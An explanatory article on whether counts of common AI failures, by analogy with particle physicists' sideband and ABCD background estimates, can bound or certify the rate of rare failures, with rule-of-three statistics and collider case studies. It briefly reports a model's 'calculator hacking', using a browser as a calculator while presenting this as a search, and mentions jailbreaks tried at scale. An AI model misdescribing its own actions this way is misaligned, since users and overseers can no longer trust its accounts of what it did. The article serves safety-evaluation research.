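# Sideband extrapolation and rare AI failures: can behaviour on neighbouring inputs certify that a model is safe?

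## The problem of failures too rare to observe

Sideband extrapolation uses counts from neighbouring regions of data to predict how often something happens in a region nobody has examined. Particle physicists routinely use it when searching for a new particle. They need to know how many ordinary collisions would appear in the region where they are looking for the particle, so they count ordinary collisions in nearby regions and extrapolate the trend.

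The method appeals to people who test AI because some of the worst failures happen too rarely to count, while milder or more easily provoked failures are common enough to measure. If counts of the common failures predicted the rate of the rare ones, developers could estimate that rate without waiting for the rare failures to happen.

### Small tests and large-scale use

Before releasing a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), developers send it queries and grade the replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late June 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 2.627 billion messages a day on its consumer plans, nearly six times as many as a year earlier.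 The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion.

Some tests are much larger than a few thousand queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. In June 2025, ChatGPT received about 1.3 million messages every 43 seconds.

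Suppose a model fails dangerously once in ten million replies. A test of one million replies would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of catching the failure, but at 2.6 billion messages a day, users would meet it about 260 times daily. Williams and colleagues give this same case as a limit of their simulation method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical floor higher, at one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day.

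The same arithmetic applies to deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million attempts after deployment.

Tests also miss failures because the test queries differ from what users send, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. Jones and colleagues rightly distinguish this from the problem of scale. A developer can reduce distribution shift by collecting more realistic queries, but even a random sample of real use will miss most one-in-ten-million failures if it contains only a million queries.

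### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures in it does still prove something, and it is easy to work out how much. Let p be the probability that a model gives an unacceptable reply to a randomly drawn query. A tester sends n independent queries and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would take a great deal of luck, so the clean run is evidence that p is small. To turn that into a limit, the tester decides how much luck is too much to believe in, by convention 5 per cent, and finds the value of p at which a clean run would need exactly that:

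(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, after n tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n, n tests would produce three failures on average, and would produce none about 5 per cent of the time.

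The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, aimed it at surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications at all. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. (At exactly 30 the true limit is 9.5 per cent and the rule gives 10, so little is lost.) Eypasch and colleagues took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the good title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?*

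For a language model, the problem is that n must be very large. The table shows, for three target failure rates, how many tests without a failure the rule requires, how long ChatGPT took to receive that many messages in June 2025, and how many failures a day a model would still produce at exactly the target rate.

| Target failure rate | Clean tests needed | Equivalent ChatGPT traffic | Failures per day at the target |
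|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 300,000 | 10 seconds | 26,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) | 30 million | 16 minutes | 260 |
| 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) | 3 billion | 27 hours | 2 or 3 |

A large developer could run the test in the top row. The test in the bottom row would require grading more than a day's traffic from the world's most popular chatbot and finding no bad replies. If a test finds one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so it takes 47 million queries to support a claim that 30 million clean ones would have supported. Engineers of safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, faced the same statistical problem decades ago.

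The rule also has three conditions that are easy to break without noticing. The test queries have to be independent, and ten thousand queries made by rewording a hundred templates may provide little more evidence than a hundred would. They also have to have the same mix as the queries in the use that the tester cares about. Finally, the grader has to recognise a failure when one occurs.

Even when all of this holds, 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of the rate itself. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3 per cent, which over 2.6 billion messages a day comes to nearly eight million failures. The true number could be zero, so this figure should not be read as a forecast. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that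 it can overstate how common these side effects are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. It recommends using all the other information available about the event, instead of relying only on the fact that it was never observed. Physicists do something similar with sidebands, except that their extra information consists of counts.

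### Counting on either side of a bump

At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors record the debris from proton collisions. Physicists call each recorded collision an event. From the debris they can calculate the mass of the particle that might have produced it, and they plot the number of events at each mass. Events from well-understood processes, called the background, form a smooth slope on the plot. A new particle would add events clustered around its own mass, making a bump on the slope. These extra events are the signal, and the part of the plot where physicists expect the bump is the signal region.

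A background event inside the signal region can look exactly like a signal event, so physicists can't pick out the background events one by one and have to estimate how many there are. The CMS Open Data Guide's *Background Modelling Techniques*, written for people working with data from one of the collider's big detectors, describes the usual method. Physicists fit a smooth curve to the data on either side of the expected bump, in regions called sidebands, and read off the curve's height in the middle. Sidebands are a type of control region, a region full of background and nearly free of signal that physicists use to estimate the background in the signal region.

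In a hypothetical example, the signal region runs from 120 to 130 units of mass, with 1,200 events in the ten units below it and 800 in the ten units above. A straight line predicts 1,000 background events in the signal region. If the region contains 1,150 events, it probably includes something other than background, because the excess is 150 and chance variation in the three counts would typically account for only about 39.

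But the prediction of 1,000 came from the straight line as well as from the data. A curve that falls by a constant proportion, instead of a constant amount, passes through the same two sidebands and predicts 980. Here the difference hardly matters. It would matter a lot if the sidebands were further away or the background did something peculiar in the gap, and the two sideband counts alone could not reveal either problem. The whole method rests on the assumption that the background behaves in the signal region as it does next door. (A relative of the method, called ABCD, uses two variables and predicts one region from three others, and it needs an assumption of the same sort.)

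Physicists also take a precaution called blinding. They hide the signal region from themselves until they have fixed their method, and then look at it, a step they call unblinding. Otherwise they could too easily keep adjusting the curve until the answer looked right. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes how this worked for the Higgs boson. Data collected up to the end of 2011 had hinted at a bump near 125 gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for particle masses. When new data came in, the researchers hid the masses around the bump and checked their model of the background on everything else. When they then looked at the hidden region, the bump was still there.

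Blinding does not suit every experiment. Researchers on LUX, an underground search for dark matter, told a workshop that a hidden region can contain rare events they need to see to understand their background. Instead of hiding a region, they mixed fake signals into the data and learned which ones were fake only after finishing the analysis. The LUX problem also matters for using sidebands in AI, because a background estimate built from sidebands will miss a rare kind of background that occurs only in the hidden region.

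### The same words for a language model

The same terms apply to AI models, with failures in place of collisions. The signal region is the set of inputs or outputs where failures are rare and serious. A sideband is a neighbouring set where failures are frequent enough to count. Background failures are of a kind that also occurs in the sidebands, while signal failures come from a separate mechanism that acts only in the signal region.

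Suppose a developer grades harmful replies by severity from 1 to 5, and finds grade 1 in one reply per thousand, grade 2 in one per ten thousand and grade 3 in one per hundred thousand. Grades 4 and 5 have never appeared. If the pattern continued, the developer would predict grade 5 in one reply per ten million. Testing that figure directly would take tens of millions of queries, whereas a few million are enough to establish the trend.

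The imaginary developer is worse off than the physicists, however. In a bump search, the curve is fitted to measurements on both sides of the signal region. The worst AI failures lie at the far end of a scale, with measured neighbours on one side only, so the developer has to extend the curve past the last measured point with no data beyond it as a constraint. The physicists also use the sideband prediction only as the count to expect if nothing new is present, and they then count the events in the signal region. If a separate mechanism is at work there, they can discover it this way. The developer wants to use the prediction in place of the count, at least until release, and so would learn of such a mechanism only when users reported the failures.

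### Estimates, bounds and certificates

People who say that they have "measured the risk" of a rare failure may mean quite different things by it.

An estimate is a best guess at the failure rate, so it can be too high or too low. Without looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, Williams and colleagues forecast that it would show "calculator hacking" (using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, their largest miss for the model. According to OpenAI, the median error across all their forecasts was a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but it does not rule out another miss by a factor of twenty.

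A bound under an assumption is an upper limit that holds only if some further claim is true. From about 700,000 replies in real use, Williams and colleagues could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. They assumed that at most ten new types existed and that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. The reasoning follows the rule of three, but requires a type to appear ten times rather than once and covers ten types together. At that rate a type would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is half a per cent, which for ten types adds up to at most 5 per cent. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about the audit is less well supported, because the evidence that it finds new misbehaviour comes from one fairly common case, calculator hacking.

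A certificate also sets an upper limit on the model's failure rate, with a stated confidence. It too depends on assumptions, but the tester writes them all down and can design the test so that each one holds. None of them concerns how the model behaves on untested inputs. For example, a tester who draws 30 million queries at random from a model's traffic, grades every reply correctly and finds no failures can certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails on fewer than one in ten million queries of that traffic.

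On its own, sideband reasoning gives an estimate. It gives a bound if there is a defensible assumption about how failures in the signal region relate to failures in the sidebands, for instance that failures become at least ten times rarer with each step up in severity. Evidence is needed on how often such assumptions hold for real AI systems, how large the error is when they do not, and whether any amount of sideband data could replace the assumption and so turn the bound into a certificate.

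## How physicists predict a region they have not looked at

### Averaging the two sides

In the bump search described above, the sidebands contained 1,200 and 800 events. A straight line predicted 1,000 background events, and a curve that falls by a constant proportion predicted 980. A short calculation shows where the difference of 20 comes from and how fast it grows. Choi and Oh (2019), in *Improved Extrapolation Methods of Data-driven Background Estimations in High Energy Physics*, use this calculation to introduce a harder problem.

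Let F(x) be the number of background events expected in a window of width Δ that starts at x. The signal region starts at x₀. The sidebands have the same width and start at x₀ − Δ and x₀ + Δ. If the background is smooth, a Taylor series gives both sidebands in terms of F and its derivatives at x₀:

F(x₀ − Δ) = F − ΔF′ + ½Δ²F″ − …

F(x₀ + Δ) = F + ΔF′ + ½Δ²F″ + …

In the average of the two, the slope terms cancel:

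½[F(x₀ − Δ) + F(x₀ + Δ)] = F + ½Δ²F″ + …

The error is therefore of second order in the width. It is zero if the background is a straight line, whatever the slope, and halving the width of all three windows cuts the error as a share of the count to a quarter. If the background falls by 18 per cent per window, from 1,200 to 800 over two windows, ½Δ²F″ comes to 20 events, which is the whole difference.

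With a second pair of sidebands further out, physicists can also cancel the error from curvature. Choi and Oh's formula takes two-thirds of the sum of the inner pair and subtracts one-sixth of the sum of the outer pair, leaving a fourth-order error. On the same curve, the outer sidebands would hold 1,470 and 653 events, and the formula gives 979.5, compared with a true value of 979.8.

However, the more precise formula is also more sensitive to noise in the counts. A count of n random events typically varies by about √n (Poisson variation). This gives the simple average a noise of 22 events. The four-sideband formula has a noise of 31 because it multiplies the inner counts by larger weights. When the errors from curvature and noise are combined, both formulas are typically off by about 30 events, so the four-sideband formula has no advantage at these counts. With ten times as much data, the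 simple average would typically be off by about 210 events and the four-sideband formula by about 100.

Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker give the general rule in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*. If the sidebands should hold τ times as many background events as the signal region, the estimated background in the signal region is the sideband count divided by τ. Its uncertainty is roughly the square root of the sideband count, also divided by τ. Here 2,000 sideband events and τ = 2 give 1,000 ± 22.

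They also recommend an exact test for an excess. If there is only background, each of the 3,150 events in the example (2,000 in the sidebands and 1,150 in the signal region) had a one-in-three chance of landing in the signal region. The chance that 1,150 or more would land there is about one in ten thousand. The test is exact only if τ is known exactly, and τ depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When several curves fit the sidebands, the CMS Open Data Guide recommends an F-test to decide whether a curve with more parameters fits significantly better. That test compares the curves only where there are data, so it cannot distinguish between two curves that agree in the sidebands but differ in the gap.

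### Going past the last sideband

Now put both sidebands on the same side. The straight line through them predicts 2F(x₀ − Δ) − F(x₀ − 2Δ), and the same Taylor series gives

2F(x₀ − Δ) − F(x₀ − 2Δ) = F − Δ²F″ + …

When both sidebands lie on the same side of the region, the leading error is twice as large as before and has the opposite sign. In the example, the sidebands hold 1,470 and 1,200 events, and the line predicts 930, which is 50 too low. The noise rises from 22 events to 79. Five windows past the last sideband, the line predicts minus 150 events, while the true curve still has 435. A physicist would switch to the constant-proportion curve long before that, but could not confirm from measurements on one side that the background keeps falling in the same way.

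Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out how accurately the best possible method can extrapolate a function measured at evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, with each measurement off by at most ε. They assumed that the function is analytic, which means very smooth, and that we know how smooth it is. Past x = 1, the smallest achievable error is roughly ε raised to a power α. At the edge of the data α is 1, so the prediction is about as good as the measurements. Farther out, α falls, reaching 0 at a distance that depends on the function's smoothness.

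For the function 1/(1 + x²), one of their examples, α is about a half at x = 1.1 and reaches 0 at x = 1.41. Ignoring constant factors, measurements accurate to one part in a million give a prediction accurate to one part in a thousand at x = 1.1, but only to about one part in sixty at x = 1.2.

Demanet and Townsend proved that no other procedure does meaningfully better. They constructed a function that stays within ε of zero over the whole measured range, so we cannot tell it from zero using the measurements, but grows outside that range as fast as their error limit allows. If the measurement errors are random, averaging more samples helps, but slowly.

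Physicists can't always avoid extrapolating. As Choi and Oh point out, many new processes should appear at the highest energies or in the collisions that produce the most particles, and there are no measurements beyond those extremes. The developer with the severity scale has the same problem. The usual solution is to add a second variable.

### Four boxes

CMS Open Data's teaching exercise *Introduction* uses collisions in which a Higgs boson turns into two taus, heavy relatives of the electron. One tau in each pair decays into a muon, another relative of the electron. The troublesome background is jets, sprays of particles that the detector can mistake for taus. Simulations of these jets are unreliable, so physicists estimate their number from the data.

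Two properties help. A Higgs boson has no electric charge, so its two taus must have opposite charges, whereas jets mistaken for taus come with equal charges nearly as often. And a muon from a real tau usually travels alone, or "isolated", whereas a muon from a jet usually has other particles around it. The two properties divide the events into four boxes, here with invented counts:

| | Muon isolated | Muon not isolated |
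|---|---|---|
| Opposite charges | A (signal region) | B: 440 |
| Same charges | C: 200 | D: 400 |

Among events with a muon that is not isolated, opposite charges are 440/400 = 1.1 times as common as same charges. If that ratio also holds for isolated muons, box A should contain 1.1 × 200 = 220 background events. This is the ABCD estimate:

N_A = N_B × N_C / N_D

(Physicists have never agreed on which letter to give the signal region. Choi and Oh call it D, and the CMS Open Data Guide calls it C.)

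The formula follows from independence. Let there be N background events, of which a share p have opposite charges and a share q have isolated muons. If the two properties are independent, knowing one is no help in guessing the other, and the expected counts are

N_A = Npq, N_B = Np(1 − q), N_C = N(1 − p)q, N_D = N(1 − p)(1 − q)

In N_B × N_C / N_D the factors (1 − p) and (1 − q) cancel, leaving Npq.

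The counts in the three sidebands are subject to Poisson variation, and so therefore is the estimate. When quantities are multiplied or divided, the squares of their proportional uncertainties add up, and for a count of n that square is 1/n. The proportional uncertainty here is

√(1/440 + 1/200 + 1/400) ≈ 0.099

which makes the prediction 220 ± 22. The count in A would itself vary by about √220 ≈ 15, so the difference between count and prediction would typically be about 26. If physicists opened box A and found 300 events, the excess of 80 would be about three times the typical variation. The smallest sideband matters most: with 8 events in C instead of 200, the prediction would be 8.8 ± 3.2, and no amount of extra data in B and D would improve it much.

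### Why zero correlation is not enough

People often check whether two variables are independent by calculating their linear correlation, which measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between them. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2020) warn in *ABCDisCo* that two variables can have zero linear correlation and still depend on each other, and that this dependence generally invalidates the estimate.

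The ABCD estimate can be badly wrong even when its two variables have zero linear correlation. Suppose a variable f takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often among 900 background events, and g is the square of f. Their linear correlation is exactly zero, because g is high at both ends of f. If the signal region is f = 1 and g = 1, it contains 300 background events. But no event has f = 1 and g = 0, so box B is empty and the ABCD estimate is zero.

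For one fixed pair of thresholds, the estimate only requires that passing one threshold be independent of passing the other. Kasieczka and colleagues say the estimate is more robust if independence holds over a range of thresholds. To achieve this, they propose training neural networks to produce the two variables, with a penalty on distance correlation, which is zero only if the variables are fully independent. The training needs labelled background events, which usually come from simulation. Alvarez, Da Rold and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference*, note that it is odd to use simulations to improve a method meant to reduce reliance on them.

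Physicists cannot check whether independence holds using the three sideband counts alone. Under independence the background has three unknowns (N, p and q), so some choice of them will fit any three counts perfectly. Evidence for independence has to come from elsewhere, mostly from closure tests, in which physicists apply the method to a region whose true count they can measure.

### When the variables are slightly related

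In practice the two variables are rarely quite independent. Choi and Oh describe a weak dependence by writing the background distribution as

P(x, y) = P₁(x) × P₂(y) × [1 + ε(x, y)]

where ε is small everywhere, and zero if x and y are independent. Let Σ be the average of ε over a region. The true count in the signal region is then the count expected under independence multiplied by 1 + Σ. The ABCD estimate, from neighbouring regions of widths Δx and Δy, is the same count multiplied by

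1 + Σ + (∂Σ/∂x × ∂Σ/∂y − ∂²Σ/∂x∂y) ΔxΔy + …

The term in brackets is the error. Like the error of the sideband average, it is second order in the widths. Since Σ is small, the product of its two slopes is usually even smaller, which leaves the mixed derivative ∂²Σ/∂x∂y. This derivative measures how much the effect of x grows as y rises. If high values of x and y tend to occur together, it is typically positive and the estimate is too low.

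The expansion is valid only if Σ changes slowly and the regions are narrow, but many signal regions are not narrow ("nine jets or more" has no upper edge). Choi and Oh argue that the estimate still works if the number of events falls steeply, because nearly all the events in an open-ended region then lie close to its boundary. That seems right for the total count, but it also makes the total a poor guide to the far end of the region.

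They correct for dependence by measuring the error it causes one step back from the target region. They tried this on a million simulated collisions that produced a pair of top quarks and extra jets. They wanted to predict how many events had at least nine jets, including at least three that appeared to come from bottom quarks ("b-jets"). The sidebands were the events with seven or eight jets, plus those with nine or more jets but only two b-jets.

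In the extended method, physicists first use the seven-jet events to make an ABCD estimate of how many eight-jet events have at least three b-jets. Those events are in a sideband, so physicists can count them and divide the true number by the estimate. The result is the interaction factor, κ, which is 1 if the variables are independent and above 1 if the estimate is too low. They then make the ordinary ABCD estimate for nine or more jets from the eight-jet events and multiply it by κ. In the simulation, plain ABCD missed the true total by 18 per cent, while the extended method came within 5 per cent.

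Choi and Oh also give a version with eight control regions, which form a three-by-three grid with the signal region. The grid contains four overlapping two-by-two blocks, and physicists can measure κ in the three that leave out the signal region. The formula is equivalent to applying the ABCD rule to those three values to predict the fourth. The extended method therefore replaces plain ABCD's assumption that κ is 1 with the assumption that κ changes in a regular way from block to block.

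The extended method also needs more data, because its eight-region formula divides by the fourth power of the count in the middle of the grid. A 1 per cent error in that count becomes a 4 per cent error in the prediction. Choi and Oh's results fluctuated more with the extended method than with plain ABCD, and they advise physicists to choose between the two based on how many background events they have.

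Choi and Oh's simulation exposed another weakness, which more control regions would not fix. They tried to predict the momentum of the sixth most energetic jet in events with nine or more jets. That jet's momentum did not go as high in events with seven or eight jets, so the prediction ended at a lower momentum than the true distribution. An estimate made by reweighting sideband events cannot contain anything more extreme than those events. Choi and Oh suggest fitting a smooth curve to fill the gap, but this brings back the problem of extending a curve past the data.

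Physicists at CMS have used the nine-box grid to look for soft unclustered energy patterns, a hypothetical signature in which many slow particles fly off in all directions. The CMS Collaboration's *Search for soft unclustered energy patterns produced in association with a W* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the extended method cut the error from 25 per cent to 2 in collisions with a W boson, and from 20 per cent to 5 in collisions with a Z. This improvement doesn't carry over automatically. In the collaboration's *Search for soft unclustered energy patterns in proton-proton collisions* (2026), the physicists tested the method on a different jet in the same events, where they could count the answer. The prediction differed from the count by enough that they allowed for a 50 per cent error in the predicted total.

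### Signal in the sidebands

So far we have treated the sidebands as pure background. But a new particle would usually produce some events there too, which would raise the background estimate and make the excess in the signal region look smaller.

Let δ be the ratio of signal events to background events in a region. If the background obeys the ABCD rule exactly and the δs in the sidebands are small, the predicted background is too high by a factor of about 1 + δ_B + δ_C − δ_D. Physicists had generally been satisfied if the sidebands contained little signal compared with background. Kasieczka and colleagues showed that this is not enough, because a search for a rare particle may have little signal in the signal region as well. They define the normalised signal contamination

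r = (δ_B + δ_C − δ_D) / δ_A

and require it to be much smaller than 1. Box D differs from the signal region in both variables and should contain very little signal, so r is normally positive.

In their example, the signal region has about 1,000 background events and a signal of 10 per cent, or 100 events. The true p-value, which is the chance that background alone would produce a count at least that high, is 0.0015, or about one in 670. If box B contains 4 per cent signal, the predicted background rises to 1,040 and the apparent excess falls from 100 to 60. Physicists who ignored the contamination would then report a p-value of 0.03, or about one in 33, which many physicists would consider unremarkable. With 6 per cent signal in box B, they would report 0.1.

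Adding a margin of error to account for the problem doesn't help either. With 4 per cent contamination, a further uncertainty of 5 per cent on the background raises the p-value to 0.16, and one of 10 per cent raises it to 0.29. This guards against false discoveries but can hide a real particle.

A better remedy is to fit all four boxes at once. The ATLAS experiment did this in *A search for prompt lepton-jets in pp collisions* (2012), after noting that the plain method fails when the sidebands contain much signal or there are too few events. The physicists use simulation to predict how the signal would be spread over the boxes, then find the amounts of signal and background that best explain all four counts. As *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024) explains, the independent background is described by three unknowns, which leaves one of the four counts to determine the strength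 of the signal.

I think this fit is worth its limitations when physicists know what signal they are looking for, because they need a model of the signal to know how much of it to expect in each sideband. The fit uses the fourth count to estimate the signal, so there is still no count left to test independence.

### Many variables at once

ABCD uses two variables and a threshold on each. Alvarez and colleagues list both as limitations, because physicists often measure many useful variables, and a threshold treats an event just over the line like one far beyond it. They propose a statistical model that gives every event a probability of belonging to each type of signal or background. In a simplified test, it measured signals of 1 and 0.5 per cent better than ABCD did. The model can use any number of variables, but their version still requires the variables to be independent within each type.

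Manole, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Background Modeling for Double Higgs Boson Production*, work with variables that are not independent. They study the search for collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once. Each Higgs boson most often decays into two bottom quarks, so the signature is four b-jets, and describing the four jets takes sixteen numbers. Events in which the detector identifies only three b-jets look similar, contain almost no signal and are several times as common. The signal region contains events whose jets pair up to give roughly the mass of the Higgs boson, and the control region surrounds it. This again makes four boxes, with these counts in their simulation:

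| | Control region | Signal region |
|---|---|---|
| Three b-jets | 159,427 | 201,568 |
| Four b-jets | 22,053 | to predict (actually 28,980) |

Plain ABCD predicts 22,053 × 201,568 / 159,427 ≈ 27,880 events, which is about 4 per cent too few. Chance variation would typically account for less than 1 per cent. Physicists also need to know how the background is distributed over the sixteen variables, because some combinations of values look much more like a pair of Higgs bosons than others.

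The common approach learns a density ratio. Physicists train a classifier, here a neural network, to tell four-b-jet events from three-b-jet events in the control region. If it gives an event a 20 per cent chance of having four b-jets, then one event of that kind has four b-jets for every four that have three. The physicists then count each three-b-jet event of that kind in the signal region as a quarter of a background event. In effect this is ABCD with a separate ratio for every kind of event. It assumes that the ratio the classifier learned in the control region remains correct in the signal region, where the classifier was not trained.

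Manole and colleagues offer an alternative that compares the control region with the signal region using only three-b-jet events, then applies the result to four-b-jet events. A classifier can't be used for this comparison. The two regions don't overlap, so it would separate them perfectly and the density ratio would be undefined.

Instead they use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. They calculate the cheapest way of moving the three-b-jet events from the control region into the signal region, where the cost of a move is roughly how much energy has to shift to turn one event's jets into the other's. They then move the four-b-jet events in the same way. The assumption here is that a single set of moves is right for both kinds of event. (For the total number of events they fall back on plain ABCD.)

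To compare the methods, Manole and colleagues trained further classifiers to tell each predicted background from the true one. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. The uncorrected three-b-jet events scored 0.584. All the corrected versions scored much closer to 0.5, though the classifiers could still tell them from the true background. The density ratio did best, but they acknowledge that it had an advantage because the classifier that judged it had the same design as the one that produced it.

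Manole and colleagues think having two methods is useful mainly because each can check the other. The methods rest on different assumptions and gave similar answers, which is evidence for the estimates because the methods would often disagree if one assumption failed. But their agreement doesn't show how large the error is, and Manole and colleagues leave the uncertainty of both methods as an open problem.

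Neural networks can also perform the extrapolation more directly. *Data-driven Estimation of Background Distribution through Neural Autoregressive Flows* (2020) describes a network that learns how the distribution of many related variables changes from one control region to the next, and extrapolates that change into the signal region.

Every such method must assume something about how the signal region relates to the control region. Manole and colleagues point out that if the distribution in the signal region is unconstrained relative to the control region, an estimator cannot be consistent, which means it cannot be relied on to approach the right answer as the data grow without limit.

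The tau example shows why. Two worlds could have exactly the same events in boxes B, C and D, yet a background in box A of 220 in one and 2,200 in the other. The difference could come from an unknown process that produces only jets that look like isolated muons with oppositely charged partners. Any method that uses only B, C and D must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Collecting more events in those three boxes would make the wrong answer more precise, and measuring sixteen variables for each event would not help either.

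Even after opening box A, physicists would know only the sum of background and signal there, so 1,980 unexpected events could come from a new particle or a peculiar background. Statisticians say the background is not identifiable, meaning that different backgrounds are compatible with the same data, however much of it there is. To narrow the possibilities, physicists need a reason from outside the data to believe that the signal region resembles its neighbours, such as a theory of the background or a record of similar predictions that turned out to be right.

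## How well sideband predictions have held in particle physics

Physicists have a long record of sideband predictions because they normally run closure tests on a background estimate before relying on it. They call the fractional difference between the predicted and true counts the non-closure.

### From simulation to unblinding

Physicists usually test the ABCD estimate first on simulated background, where they know the count in every box. If the estimate is wrong there, they can choose other variables or correct later predictions by the interaction factor κ found in the simulation. Because a simulation may misrepresent how two variables are related, they repeat the test on real collisions in a validation region, which lies close to the signal region but should contain almost no signal. They include any remaining disagreement as an extra uncertainty on the final prediction before they unblind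 the signal region.

In *Search for long-lived particles decaying in the CMS endcap muon detectors* (2021), the CMS Collaboration looked for hypothetical particles that travel several metres before decaying in the outermost part of the detector, where steel plates alternate with instruments for tracking muons. Such a decay would set off a shower of particles and leave a dense cluster of hits. Ordinary long-lived particles, such as neutral kaons, can leave clusters too, and most of these come from other collisions at nearly the same moment.

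The physicists' two variables were the number of hits in the cluster and the angle between the cluster and the momentum missing from the main collision. A new particle would carry momentum away unseen, so its cluster should lie roughly in the direction of the missing momentum. A kaon from an unrelated collision could leave a cluster at any angle, however many hits it produces, so the physicists had reason to expect the two variables to be independent for these kaons.

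Box B (many hits, wrong direction) contained 3 events, box C (few hits, right direction) contained 47, and box D contained 96. The ABCD estimate is therefore 3 × 47 / 96 ≈ 1.5 ± 0.9, and the physicists found 3 events in the signal region. Their published prediction, 2.0 ± 1.0, is higher because it comes from a fit to all four boxes, including the 3 events in the signal region.

One validation region contained clusters that arrived too early, and the other contained clusters that had failed an identification step. The predictions were 1.3 and 1.4 events, each with an uncertainty of 0.6, and each region contained 2. The predictions agree with the counts, but the numbers are very small. Across both regions, the prediction was 2.7 events and the count was 4. A true average of 9 would still produce 4 or fewer about one time in twenty, so an estimate that was too low by a factor of three could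 have passed.

### A background missing from the closure test

CMS physicists later looked for similar particles in a different set of collisions (*Search for b hadron decays to long-lived particles*, 2025). They selected events with a muon from the decay of a b hadron, a particle containing a bottom quark. B hadrons usually come in pairs, and the second one might decay into the new particle, so the signal region consisted of clusters with more than 310 hits roughly opposite the muon.

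This time part of the background was not independent. An ordinary b hadron on the far side can produce a jet, and very occasionally some of the jet gets through the steel and makes a cluster. These clusters also tend to lie opposite the muon. The physicists measured how often this happens using other collisions, which had produced a W boson and jets. They found one signal-like cluster for every 4.7 million to 100 million jets, depending on the jet's momentum. They applied these rates to the jets in their own data, subtracted the result from the three sidebands, and used ABCD only for the rest:

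| | B | C | D | A (signal region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters from jets (estimated) | 41 | 16,130 | 5,701 | 156 |
| Other background | 19 | 42,600 | 51,340 | 16 (ABCD estimate) |
| Events counted | 60 | 58,760 | 57,043 | 181 |

The total prediction for the signal region was 172 events, with an uncertainty of +32 and −23, so the count of 181 fits well. However, only 16 of the 172 came from ABCD. If ABCD had been applied to the raw counts, it would have predicted 60 × 58,760 / 57,043 ≈ 62 events. The excess would have been 119, more than ten times the typical variation, and physicists who trusted the formula would have announced a false discovery.

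One closure test of the ABCD method gave an encouraging result. For clusters that had arrived at the wrong time, the method predicted 94.6 ± 8.6 events, and 95 were observed. But these clusters come from other collisions, and none come from the jets that produced most of the background in the signal region. The test therefore supported the method only for background from other collisions.

The physicists avoided the mistake because they already knew that jets could get through the steel. They ran two more tests, at smaller angles to the muon, where they expected most of the background to come from jets. They predicted 20 and 36 events and counted 18 and 40. After that, they saw no need to add an uncertainty for the method.

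Physicists have to check for this problem anew in each search. In the 2021 search, shielding and the rejection of clusters near jets made the jet background negligible. The collaboration's *Search for long-lived particles decaying in the CMS muon detectors* (2024) used three categories of event, and in one of them jets made the variables depend on each other. According to Fermilab LPC's student tutorial *Background Estimation*, low-momentum particles should be the only source of background when ABCD is used in this kind of search. By the same reasoning, a developer could not assume that a method that passed a closure test on one language model would also pass on the next.

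### Training two variables to be independent

In these searches, physicists could find suitable variables by thinking about where the background came from. That is harder when signal and background look alike. In one CMS search, the signal would be a pair of top squarks, hypothetical partners of the top quark, decaying into two top quarks and six other jets. The background, ordinary pairs of top quarks with extra jets, looks much the same.

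The CMS Collaboration's *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025) starts from ABCDisCo, the neural-network method described above, and adds to its penalty on distance correlation a penalty on non-closure itself. The method is called ABCDisCoTEC, where the last three letters stand for "training enhanced with closure", and the new penalty is

[(N_A × N_D − N_B × N_C) / (N_A × N_D + N_B × N_C)]²

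for simulated background events. It is zero when the ABCD estimate is exactly right and approaches 1 as the estimate gets worse.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the penalty. Event counts give no such direction, because they stay the same until an event crosses a boundary and then jump. The physicists therefore counted an event near a boundary partly in one box and partly in the next. They also moved the boundaries at random during training so that the estimate would work for many thresholds.

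A network can satisfy both penalties and still separate signal from background poorly. This happened in some training runs, where the events piled up in the four corners of the plane and distance correlation and non-closure were both close to zero. The training therefore also has to reward the network for telling signal from background, but distance correlation rose as the network got better at this.

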